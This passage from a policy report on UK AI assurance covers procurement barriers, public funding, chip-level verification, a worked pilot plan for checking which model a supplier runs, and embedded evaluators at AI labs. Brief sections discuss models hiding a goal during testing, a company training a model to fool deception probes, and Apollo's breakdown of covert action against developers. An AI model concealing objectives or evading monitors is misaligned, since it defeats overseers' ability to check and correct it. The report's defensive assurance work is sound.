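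DSIT considered addressing quality by certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes or accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals, probably AI auditors. This may help a ministry choose an auditor, but it won't show whether a particular attestation tool works. Existing assurance certificates also lacked accreditation from the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks the organisations issuing certificates. After the roadmap appeared, UKAS reported that it was developing accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so certification against it won't show whether a particular tool works either.

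The work on access to information is more directly useful for pilots. According to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap*, some assurance services need full access to a system's internals and others need only documents. DSIT also raised the possibility of secure environments where assurers could test a system without taking confidential information away. If there were an agreed list of what each kind of check requires, a contract manager could attach it to a tender, and suppliers would find it harder to refuse all access on grounds of confidentiality.

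BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium. Other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists five strands of work, each with a first-year deliverable. The consortium started nine months after the roadmap, so its first year runs to about June 2027. A buyer planning a pilot before then will probably have to write its own requirements.

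The innovation fund ought to matter most for pilots. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists pilot projects and prototypes among the things the fund will support. Karner, Knack and colleagues (*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, 2026) expected applications to open in spring 2026. But techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference on 28 September, still included a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

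Most of the fund may already have gone to one organisation. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records an award to NPL of £10.5 million before VAT for four years from April 2026. DSIT made the award without a competition, saying it saw no reasonable alternative for technical reasons. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only £500,000 is left for other work.

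This may still be a reasonable use of the money, because buyers can't compare tools without common measurements and no single buyer would pay to develop them. NPL also plans to support companies and researchers that want to pilot technical assurance tools. But £10.5 million over four years is about £2.6 million a year, and it has to cover research, industry support and coordination. NPL's notice for an event on 10 November 2026, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, promised details of "future funding and support opportunities", so NPL is probably the first place for a tool maker to ask about a pilot grant.

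### The missing demand

None of the roadmap's four actions requires a buyer to ask for evidence. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a blog post by wildandempty, observes that the roadmap shapes the market but does not discuss regulating products. A year earlier, Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) had called for a three-year plan to introduce mandatory assurance standards. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that an interviewee for Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), who works on audit certification, thought widespread compulsory auditing would be the most straightforward way to make assurance a profession. The institute itself concluded that government action and market incentives would work best together.

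A legal requirement would create demand almost at once, but if it arrived before the tools worked, buyers would comply by collecting paperwork. (Policymakers have a similar disagreement about whether to prove location checks on exported chips at scale before requiring them.) Partnership on AI's work for 2026 includes the question of what creates real demand rather than "performative compliance", as well as the gap in assurance for developing countries.

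The state can also create demand by buying. In August 2026 the British government opened the first competitions in a £100 million scheme to buy research and development from British AI companies. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), winners can receive some of the money upfront where appropriate, and keep the intellectual property they create. Upfront payment helps a small company that can't afford to wait, and keeping the intellectual property helps it sell its tool elsewhere after the pilot. The November Budget added £80 million for this kind of procurement, which techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls a "demand-side mechanism".

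So far the scheme has done little directly for assurance. ITPro's *Government launches AI competition to help UK firms improve public services* lists four competitions, on health services, computing infrastructure, defence data and the risks of AI agents. The last, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is the closest to assurance. Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first two winners on 2 December. A competition for ways to provide evidence of which model a public service is running would fit the scheme's terms, and even a small share of the scheme's budget would exceed what seems to remain in the innovation fund.

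Buyers could also agree to accept the same evidence, which costs much less. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, published in December 2026, argues that reusable evidence would reduce cost and duplication for buyers and suppliers. If all twelve public bodies in the worked example shared a requirement, the supplier would see £960,000 of demand instead of £80,000, without any new law or subsidy.

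### Defence and security buyers

Karner and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, and Imperial College London, found six obstacles to the supply of AI assurance in defence and security and eight to demand. Their study used 15 interviews and a review of published material, carried out between August and October 2025. They found these obstacles even though defence and security should be one of the easier markets to get started, since mistakes can cost lives, budgets are large, and some of the buyers know the technology very well.

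Karner and colleagues report that suppliers have little incentive to develop assurance products if they don't know whether a project will continue and grow after its pilot. A start-up may be unable to accept a contract that takes away its rights to the tool or offers no clear prospect of further income. Under official guidance, AI should be "safe" or "responsible", but the guidance doesn't specify what a supplier must measure, so even willing suppliers have to guess what to build.

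Many buyers are no better placed to start. Procurement staff may not know what evidence they can ask suppliers to produce, and some people assume that somebody has already assured every system they buy. Much of the money for autonomous systems in British defence will not arrive until 2027. Police organisations also can't describe sensitive needs to the whole market and tend to go back to the same few vetted companies, so the maker of a new tool may never hear that anyone wants it.

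Fifteen interviews can't show how common each obstacle is, and the study covers advice and training as well as technical tools. Still, it suggests that high stakes and large budgets are not enough to stop buyers, suppliers and funders from waiting for one another to move first.

One official described an arrangement in which government would set the criteria and thresholds, contractors and other outside firms would test systems against them, and government would then validate the results itself or through a third party. This might help because suppliers would know what to build before spending money on it. Karner and colleagues also suggest multi-year partnerships, subsidies for putting assurance into practice, and trials in which outside assurers assess individual models in low-risk uses.

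Low-risk trials are a reasonable way to build trust, but they may make a good tool look unnecessary because the problems it catches have minor consequences. Uncertainty about what follows a pilot is easier to reduce. A buyer can put a priced option to extend in the pilot contract and tie it to exit criteria, which are results agreed beforehand that decide whether the pilot expands, changes or stops. The supplier then knows how much an extension would pay, and the buyer pays for it only if the tool works.

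### The case for public money for hardware

Most of these tools could be on sale fairly soon if somebody ordered them. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in an essay for IFP, a Washington think tank, that verification built into AI chips is a harder case and that the market will not produce it in time.

AI has been compared with the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers were reluctant to pay because only sellers knew how far a car had travelled. Once sellers could prove the mileage, the market grew. Similarly, AI developers can't easily prove how they trained a model or which safeguards it has without giving an outsider access to the model.

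The comparison works only if the seller can't wind the odometer back, so much of the proposed design is meant to prevent tampering. An extra "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip and control part of its data path, so that it could check claims without relying on the rest of the machine. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both, and opening it would erase the system's secrets and disable the chip. The owner could then prove, for example, that a model had passed a test, or how much computing its training had used, without revealing anything else.

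Ammann and Dalrymple give three reasons why companies won't build this technology soon enough. First, no existing company has the right combination of skills, money and incentives. Second, private firms tend to undersupply public goods such as safety and cybersecurity; they cite the continuing cost of ransomware as an example. Third, they expect data centres built over the next few years to hold most future AI hardware, so a technology that arrives late will miss most of that hardware.

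They propose a public or partly public programme of about $30 million over three years. It could follow the model of DARPA, the US defence research agency, with several teams competing on different designs. Or a focused research organisation, a non-profit set up to solve one technical problem, could work faster with a single team. Either way, the designs would be open so outsiders could look for flaws. The programme would aim for technology readiness level (TRL) 5 to 6, a prototype shown to work in a relevant environment, and industry would then take over.

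The argument about incentives is plausible, and $30 million is small for this industry. However, the essay gives no breakdown of the sum. TRL 5 to 6 also stops short of a trial at an operating site, so pilots would need separate funding.

The timetable is a bigger problem. A three-year programme starting in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2029. Harack and colleagues estimate that new chip features would then take several years to spread. That would push widespread use into the 2030s, after much of the construction that Ammann and Dalrymple want to influence. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* points out that replacing or retrofitting older chips also gets harder as more of them accumulate. This is a good reason to start soon, and also a reason to fund devices that sit outside the chips, because operators can add those to existing data centres.

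### Whether commercial demand will do the job

Confidential computing is the obvious counterexample to Ammann and Dalrymple's argument. Chip makers and cloud companies are already developing it for AI because customers want to protect their data. Egan writes in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that this work is moving ahead as companies race to adopt AI, with little input from the wider security community. NVIDIA's monitoring service is already widely used, and Ansari found that most governance mechanisms have a commercial technical basis.

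MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that verification can build on the same foundation, while purpose-built hardware has long lead times. A ministry that wants results in 2027 has to start with equipment that suppliers can already buy.

The commercial products are far from finished. Egan writes that they still need efficient attestation, secure links between chips and memory protection, among other things, before they can protect whole clusters of AI chips. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026) is more critical, although its author believes in the technology. It describes a list of vulnerabilities that grows every year and attestation infrastructure that does not work at scale. Commercial demand might eventually get these faults fixed, since they affect paying customers too.

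Commercial customers are less likely to pay for assurance claims they don't need. A bank that rents GPUs wants to know that the data centre's operator can't read its data. A ministry wants to know which model its supplier is running. Attestation can support both claims, but the ministry also needs an approved hash for the model, an audit linked to that hash, and someone to update both when the model changes. The bank has no reason to pay for these extra items. Few commercial customers, if any, will pay for protection against a hostile state that owns the building and can open the machines.

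The answer depends on the adversary. If a ministry is worried about a cost-cutting supplier, the market will probably provide most of the hardware, and a fairly small amount of public money could pay for the missing parts. Ammann and Dalrymple have a much stronger case where the verifier distrusts a government, because nothing adequate is on the market and companies have little reason to build it.

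### When a tool adds too little

Some techniques may stall for a simpler reason, which is that they tell the buyer little beyond what a contract and an ordinary audit already would. The yearly value of an extra check is roughly:

V = p × (d₁ − d₀) × L

Here p is the chance that the supplier breaks the claim during the year, L is the loss if nobody notices, d₀ is the chance that existing checks catch the breach, and d₁ is the chance with the new tool added. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that its supplier will switch models, and that an unnoticed switch would cost £200,000 in overpayment and poor letters. Its audit and occasional behavioural tests would catch 60% of switches, and adding recomputation would raise this to 95%. Recomputation is then worth 0.05 × 0.35 × £200,000, or £3,500 a year. If it costs £60,000 a year, the ministry is right not to buy it.

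With the other figures unchanged, the check would pay for itself only if the loss exceeded about £3.4 million. A loss that large is implausible for draft letters that a clerk reads before sending, but quite possible for a model that decides who receives a pension.

Cheap tests make it harder to justify expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues exposed suspect resellers without the resellers' help, so a costlier technique should be credited only with the model switches that such tests would miss. But buyers easily overestimate d₀. Neither a contract clause that forbids switching models nor an audit before signing can by itself detect a later switch. The formula also leaves out deterrence, which lowers p, and the benefit to other buyers who learn from the result.

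The defence study offers some support for this explanation. One intelligence organisation has the skills to judge outside tools but uses them only for certain specialist tasks, so ignorance of the market can't be the whole reason for its limited use. But it built its own processes when the market barely existed, and habit and secrecy could explain its choice just as well.

A better test is to subsidise the first use and see what buyers do when the subsidy ends. Buyers who were only waiting for others to go first should keep the tool, and other bodies should start asking for it. If the tool adds too little, buyers will not renew it. Pilot funders should therefore check a year later whether the buyer renewed at full price, which measures value better than a satisfaction survey.

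### Questions that identify the barrier

A buyer can find out which barrier applies with a few letters and meetings, before spending anything on a pilot.

1. **Would a bad result lead to a different decision, and would existing checks have missed the problem?** If the answer to either part is no, the tool adds too little and the buyer should leave it alone.
2. **Will any supplier quote a price for the evidence?** The buyer should ask at least three in writing. If one offers a reasonable price, the barrier was a lack of demand, and the next tender can include the requirement.
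3. **If nobody will quote, how many other buyers would sign the same requirement?** If their combined spending would cover the development cost, the barrier is coordination, and they should buy jointly. If it falls short but the wider public would benefit, there is a case for a grant.
4. **What exactly does the supplier refuse to disclose?** A supplier that can name the item has a confidentiality problem, which checks on its own premises may solve. One that can't name anything may be objecting to the cost, or to the check itself.
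5. **Could the contract manager act on a failed check?** The buyer can test this with an invented report. If the manager doesn't know whom to call or whether to pay the invoice, the barrier is skills, and a better tool won't help.
6. **Who else has to accept the result?** For a decision inside one organisation, the buyer can write its own pass mark and needn't wait for a standard. It will need an agreed method if a court, a regulator or another country has to rely on the evidence.
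7. **Who pays in the month after the pilot ends?** If no budget holder has agreed to, the barrier is funding, and good suppliers may decline to take part however well the pilot is designed.

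## Planning a pilot around one claim and one decision

A buyer whose answers point towards a pilot can plan it in seven steps, best taken in this order: write the claim, name the decision, name the adversary, choose the evidence, choose the site, assign the three roles, and fix the exit criteria and budget. A team that starts with a tool it likes tends to test whatever claim that tool supports.

The ministry's letter-drafting service is a poor candidate because an extra check on it would be worth only about £3,500 a year. But suppose the ministry now wants the same supplier's model to sort pension applications, so that it can pay the straightforward ones without a clerk reading them first. An unnoticed switch to a worse model might then cost £8 million in wrong payments and appeals. With the same probabilities as before, the check would be worth 0.05 × 0.35 × £8 million, or £140,000 a year.

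### Write a claim that could be false

"The service uses a safe, high-quality model" is useless as a claim because no test result could contradict it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, propose a stricter form: the model reliably does a stated thing in a stated context, and the verifier can settle the matter with test cases that it controls. The ministry's claim has the same structure:

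> From April to June 2027, at least 99% of the ministry's requests went to the model files that the laboratory evaluated in January, at the same numerical precision and with the same standing instructions.

The figure of 99% is deliberate. A single technical fault would falsify a claim about every request, and no sample could confirm one.

The harder choice is how much of the service the claim should cover. Many teams write a claim about the model, although the official who relies on it cares about the whole service. A claim about the model files alone is easy to check, but the service can change a great deal while the files stay the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this "configuration drift" and mentions new tools, looser filters, and routing rules that differ between users or times of day. A claim that covered every setting would keep failing because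 of harmless changes. A reasonable compromise is to include the settings that the laboratory thinks could alter a pension decision, and to require notice of changes to the rest.

### Name the decision

The plan should name an official, a date, and what the official will do after each possible result. If the decision is small and easy to reverse, such as whether to ask for the evidence at the next renewal, people will agree to it quickly but may not take the pilot seriously. They will take a large decision seriously, such as whether the model may sort applications at all, but it puts pressure on the verifier to report no problems. The ministry could decide in stages, letting the model sort a tenth of applications first.

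"To inform the ministry's approach to AI" is not a decision, since any result would do that.

The decision also determines which errors matter. If a failed check stops payments to pensioners, the ministry can tolerate very few false alarms, but it can tolerate more if a failed check only leads to a phone call.

### Name the adversary

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. Audits at higher levels rely less on the company's honesty. They give only rough cost estimates.

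| Level | What an audit can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Negligence; a company reporting only its favourable results | Sophisticated fraud; systems the company has not disclosed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
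| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

The levels describe audits of whole companies, so a ministry with one claim about one service doesn't need to buy an audit at any level. But the levels can help it decide how much deception to guard against. An AAL-2 audit checks that the deployed model is the one the auditors examined, but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A supplier that secretly switches models to save money breaks that assumption, though it is far less capable than a hostile state. The ministry therefore needs evidence that holds up against some deliberate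 concealment.

If the plan names the strongest adversary imaginable, to be on the safe side, the pilot will need equipment that nobody sells. Leaving the adversary out is also a mistake, because a supplier can then present a test against accidental faults as protection against fraud.

### Match the evidence to the claim

Testing a model's outputs is usually the cheapest way to gather evidence, but Seth and Sankarapu, of the company Lexsi Labs, argue that it can support only some claims. A good test can settle claims about bias, robustness or the presence of an ability, because these show in the model's replies. It cannot support a claim that the model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals its objective during testing gives the same replies as a model without one.

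Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose also that a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective would fail half the time, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 2.6%. If it would always conceal the objective, a pass leaves the estimate at 5%. So the value of the test depends on how well the model can hide its objective, which the test can't measure.

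Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true. They compared 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and concluded that many of them rely on evidence no outsider can obtain. This comparison is weaker than the argument about concealment because they checked only four of the 21 against the original text.

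Their remedy is to look inside the model as well. One way is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers the model computes internally. They cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive replies in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But the researchers who tested those probes had access to the model's weights, which outside verifiers seldom get.

One reply is that good output tests and a structured safety argument together give probabilities sound enough to act on, as in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and that nothing comparable limits an AI model. They give more weight to the objection that internal evidence may be just as fragile. A probe might track a pattern unrelated to safety, or a company might train its model to satisfy the probe. They would therefore require three kinds of internal evidence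 to agree, and would narrow the claims if a pilot couldn't reproduce them.

For a buyer, the strongest reply comes from AI control, the study of safeguards that limit the damage whether or not the model has a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this is useful but note that laws often concern the model itself. A regulator may have to apply such a law, but a ministry writing its own claim can replace "the model has no hidden objective" with "the model cannot release a payment above £5,000 without a clerk's approval". Testers can check the new claim by trying to get such a payment released without approval.

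The argument about concealment also applies to a supplier that can recognise a tester's requests, so test requests have to look like the ministry's ordinary traffic.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The error rate is no higher for applicants over 80 | Output tests on a representative sample | The sample may differ from real applications |
| The model can read handwritten forms | Output tests | A failure may only mean that the tester asked badly |
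| The model in use is the one the laboratory evaluated | Output comparison, recomputation, or attestation tied to the model's hash | The supplier may recognise the tests, or route only some requests elsewhere |
| The supplier followed its own release procedure | Internal records and staff interviews | The supplier may choose which records and staff the verifier sees |
| The model has no hidden objective | Nothing adequate yet; probes and similar methods add some support | Testers cannot tell absence from concealment |

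### Choose between people and machinery

The verifier can gather evidence by sending people or by installing technical mechanisms. Brundage and colleagues give examples of both for three problems. To check whether a company has disclosed everything, auditors can offer rewards to whistleblowers or account for all its computing power. To protect secrets, they can vet their staff and give each person only part of the material, or use cryptography. To keep watch between audits, they can station someone on site or install a device that sends only a small, pre-agreed signal.

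Procedural methods need little new engineering, and an observant person can notice a problem that nobody thought to put in the claim. But these methods depend on the access the company grants, and there are too few skilled people to place one with every supplier. A technical mechanism can repeat the same check thousands of times and produce a result that outsiders can verify, but it will miss anything its designers didn't plan for.

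For AAL-3 and later AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues recommend pilots of both kinds at the leading AI companies to try existing procedural methods, test newer mechanisms in realistic settings, and publish failures as well as successes. A buyer can do this on a smaller scale by running an inspection and an automated check on the same claim. If the results disagree, one method has missed something, and the ministry learns which to keep.

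### Embedded evaluators as procedural trials

Two large trials of the procedural approach began in autumn 2026. In one, Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

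OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The other assessors have narrower jobs. METR will study a single large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

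OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors can't see internal messages and that some may speak freely only to pre-approved staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that assessors can ask to speak to others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

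Time is also a limit. Mother Jones describes an earlier investigation in which three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Apollo's plan is a good model for handling an absence claim. It breaks the question of whether models covertly work against their developers into four claims: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Each claim could be false, and each needs different evidence. A clean record of internal use is weak evidence unless the detection claim holds, because monitors that miss attempts would also produce a clean record.

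METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), produced separately from the embedded arrangement, already shows the effect of redactions. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others to go faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and describe what they affected, so readers at least know where they have to rely on its judgement.

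Anyone planning a pilot should therefore settle what the verifier may publish before settling what it may see. This can take a while. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control ten days before Anthropic's announcement. A buyer can also ask for a fuller report than the public gets. Brundage and colleagues suggest full reports for company boards and some regulators and a redacted version for everyone else, and a contract could give the ministry the full version.

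### Choose the site

The easiest place to run a pilot is the supplier's test environment, where a mistake harms nobody and engineers can change things freely. But its settings may differ from those of the live service, and Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one as a stand-in for the other. They cite a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations inside secure hardware that protected both sides' secrets. The trial worked, but only on small models that were not in production.

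Running the check in a live service shows whether it works during busy mornings, through software updates and with staff who have other work to do, but a fault in the check could disrupt payments. The ministry can reduce this risk by collecting evidence from the live service while clerks continue to read every application, and changing the procedure only after the pilot ends. Teams often choose the most cooperative site and then assume that the others will behave the same way. If the supplier runs the service from two data centres, the pilot should cover both.

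### Assign the three roles

The supplier is the prover, so the main choice is who will be the verifier. The laboratory that evaluated the model already has the skills and the reference files, but it may be reluctant to find fault with its own earlier work. A technical unit inside the ministry has no commercial tie to the supplier but may lack the expertise. A firm the supplier picks can start quickly but is the least independent.

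Who pays the verifier also matters. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work. For a single pilot, the simplest arrangement is for the ministry to pay the verifier directly.

The relying party should be one named official with the authority to act. That official, not the verifier, should decide what happens to the contract, because a verifier who also makes that decision may soften a finding that would end the supplier's business.

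### Fix the exit criteria and the budget

A pilot tests both whether the check works and whether the supplier's claim is true, and the two are easy to confuse. If the check catches the supplier switching models, the pilot has gone well even though the claim was false. The exit criteria should therefore concern the check, and the contract should separately specify what happens if the claim is false.

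Seth and Sankarapu would have the verifier or an independent body set minimum pass marks before the evaluation starts, which the supplier and verifier could agree to make stricter but not looser. Seth and Sankarapu would also fix the amount of computing in advance, for example one day on an H100 chip, so that costs don't rise and the verifier can't keep searching until it finds something. The verifier would publish a report whatever the outcome. Many plans define only success, so a disappointing pilot gets extended by default.

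The pilot's budget should not exceed the value of the decision it informs. In the ministry's case, the check would be worth £140,000 a year and cost £60,000 a year to run, a gain of £80,000 a year, or £400,000 over a five-year contract. If the check has a 70% chance of working, the pilot is worth about £280,000 to the ministry. A budget of £250,000 is just about justified, but a £50,000 overrun would bring the cost to £300,000, more than the pilot is worth.

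### A one-page plan for checking a hosted model

The ministry could realistically use four kinds of evidence for its claim. Output comparison is the cheapest, but Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether it can reliably detect changes to standing instructions or filters. For attestation, the supplier would have to move the service onto suitable hardware.

A cryptographic proof for every reply is attractive because the supplier could keep its weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each reply came from it. At the speed reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 can prove a 1,024-token request to a 400-billion-parameter model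 in about nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model.

FlashProve doesn't suit this pilot. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a pension application with its supporting documents, and needs about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. It also proves replies from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with that version, none matched its top choice at every token. So the laboratory would have to evaluate the whole-number version, and the supplier would have to serve it.

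The remaining option is recomputation with shared seeds. The supplier records the seed and settings for every request. Ministry staff mix invented applications with the real ones, and the supplier learns which are invented only after it has handed over its records. The laboratory re-runs only the invented applications, so no pensioner's data leaves the service. If the supplier diverted 1% of requests at random, the chance that at least one of 600 invented applications was diverted would be above 99%. A monthly inspection covers the filters and routing rules, which recomputation may miss.

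The pass marks below are illustrative, and a statistician should check them before anyone signs.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | From April to June 2027, at least 99% of the ministry's requests went to the model files evaluated in January, at the same precision and with the same standing instructions |
| Decision | On 30 July, the head of pension operations decides whether the model may sort a tenth of applications, with this check written into the contract |
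| Adversary | A supplier that would switch models to save money and hide it, but would not break into the laboratory or tamper with chips |
| Evidence | Recomputation of 600 invented applications; one supervised inspection of filters and routing rules each month |
| Site | The live service in both of the supplier's data centres; clerks continue to read every application |
| Prover | The supplier, which records seeds and settings for all requests |
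| Verifier | The evaluation laboratory, paid by the ministry |
| Relying party | The head of pension operations |
| Test of the check | An independent tester and two of the supplier's engineers stage 20 model switches on dates the laboratory does not know |
| Early stop | End the pilot by 31 March, with no more than £60,000 spent, if the supplier cannot provide seeds or honest trial runs fail |
| Expand | The laboratory detects at least 19 of the 20 switches and raises no more than two false alarms |
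| Change | The check meets only one of those limits, and the team can name a remedy that costs less than £50,000 |
| Stop | Any other result |
| If the claim is false | The supplier has five working days to explain; without a good explanation, the model does not sort applications |
| Publication | The laboratory publishes its method, results and any redactions by 30 September, whatever the outcome; the supplier may remove trade secrets but not findings |
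| Budget | £250,000: laboratory £90,000, supplier's engineering £70,000, independent tester £40,000, inspections £20,000, reserve £30,000 |

The plan assumes the laboratory is allowed to keep a copy of the model. If the weights are secret, the ministry should get a quote for re-running the applications on the supplier's premises before it commits to the rest of the budget.

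## Running a pilot in a public body

Under the ministry's plan, the check goes into the live pension service in April 2027. If the project team finishes the plan in early December, it will have less than four months to secure an accountable owner, a legal basis for handling the data, security approval, a way to buy the trial, the right contract terms, staff who can interpret the results, and money for the months after the pilot.

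Approvals can take longer than the engineering, especially when they happen one after another. For example, if the legal, security, procurement and finance teams each need five weeks and work in sequence from 7 December, they will finish on 26 April, almost four weeks after the pilot should have begun. If all four start on 7 December, they will finish in mid-January, leaving about eleven weeks for corrections before the pilot starts. Christmas will add a week or two in either case. The teams can work in parallel only if they all have the same document, so the project team should send out the one-page plan before it is perfect.

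### An owner who will sign

The plan names the head of pension operations as the official who acts on the result, and the same person should own the pilot. Delays usually happen because nobody wants to sign off. For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, a CETaS study, Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia about checking AI bought from companies. One interviewee suggested that a board of technical, legal and ethical specialists should advise a senior responsible officer. But such boards may not have time to review every system, and approvers may be reluctant to take final responsibility for a system that no single person fully understands. Powell and Oswald conclude that senior managers' ordinary responsibility for risk should include AI.

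The project team can speed this up by asking for a smaller commitment. In December, the head of pension operations only has to agree to decide on 30 July using the pass marks in the plan, while clerks go on reading every application. The head doesn't have to declare the model safe in December. The team should also name a deputy, since officials often change jobs.

### A legal basis for the data

Under British data protection law, the ministry needs a lawful basis for using personal data and must assess any high-risk use before starting it. If the team just asks whether a laboratory may see pension data, lawyers will probably refuse or ask for months to think. They can answer much faster if the team lists every item of data, who will see it and for how long.

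The pension pilot avoids most of the problem because the laboratory re-runs only invented applications. The lawyers will still want to know how the pilot handles three ways real data could get in: staff might create the invented applications by changing the names on real ones, the supplier's logs might contain applicants' letters as well as seeds and settings, or an inspector might see live cases while checking the routing rules.

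Powell and Oswald's template for documenting an AI system covers which statutory function the system serves, what limits apply to the data, whether its use is necessary and proportionate, and whether anyone will need the output in legal proceedings. If the ministry may withhold payment after a failed check, the laboratory should, from the first day, keep its records in a form that would stand up in court.

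Some pilots have to use real data. Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a British pilot in which researchers can ask for counts, averages and similar statistics drawn from data at two sites. A secure enclave, the protected area used in confidential computing, decrypts the two sites' totals and adds them, so neither site sees the other's figures. The system then adds random noise to each combined figure, using a Laplace distribution with a privacy setting of ε = 1, and hides any result below 5. For a simple count, which one person can change by at most 1, this noise would shift the result by more than 3 in about 5% of cases (e⁻³). An error that large hardly matters in a count of 2,000 but makes a count of 6 nearly useless.

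The team chose these settings by testing them on dummy data and consulting the US standards agency NIST. A ministry can run such tests before its lawyers finish their work, because it doesn't need permission to use dummy data.

### Security approval

Security staff will want to know about new network connections, who holds the keys, and whether anyone from outside can change the live service. They also need to know about side effects. The pension pilot sends 600 invented applications through a real payment system, so somebody has to make sure that none of them is paid and that the fraud team doesn't open cases on them. The ministry therefore needs a list of the invented applications that the supplier can't see.

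Rehearsing the check on invented data is the best way to start early. Security staff can watch it run and raise specific objections, which takes less time than imagining every possible fault from a diagram.

### The enclave trials

A harder approval arises when both sides have secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safity Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on a way for an evaluator to test a model without either side seeing the other's material. This is the secure-hardware trial that Brundage and colleagues cite. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how it worked:

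1. Each organisation set up a server for its own asset, the model or the test questions, and made a fake version with the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using the fakes and submitted the code, along with rules on what could go in and come out.
3. Both organisations read the code and approved it. They could also check, through attestation, that the enclave was running the agreed software.
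4. The real assets travelled over an encrypted channel to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The test ran, the researcher received the result, and the enclave shut down.

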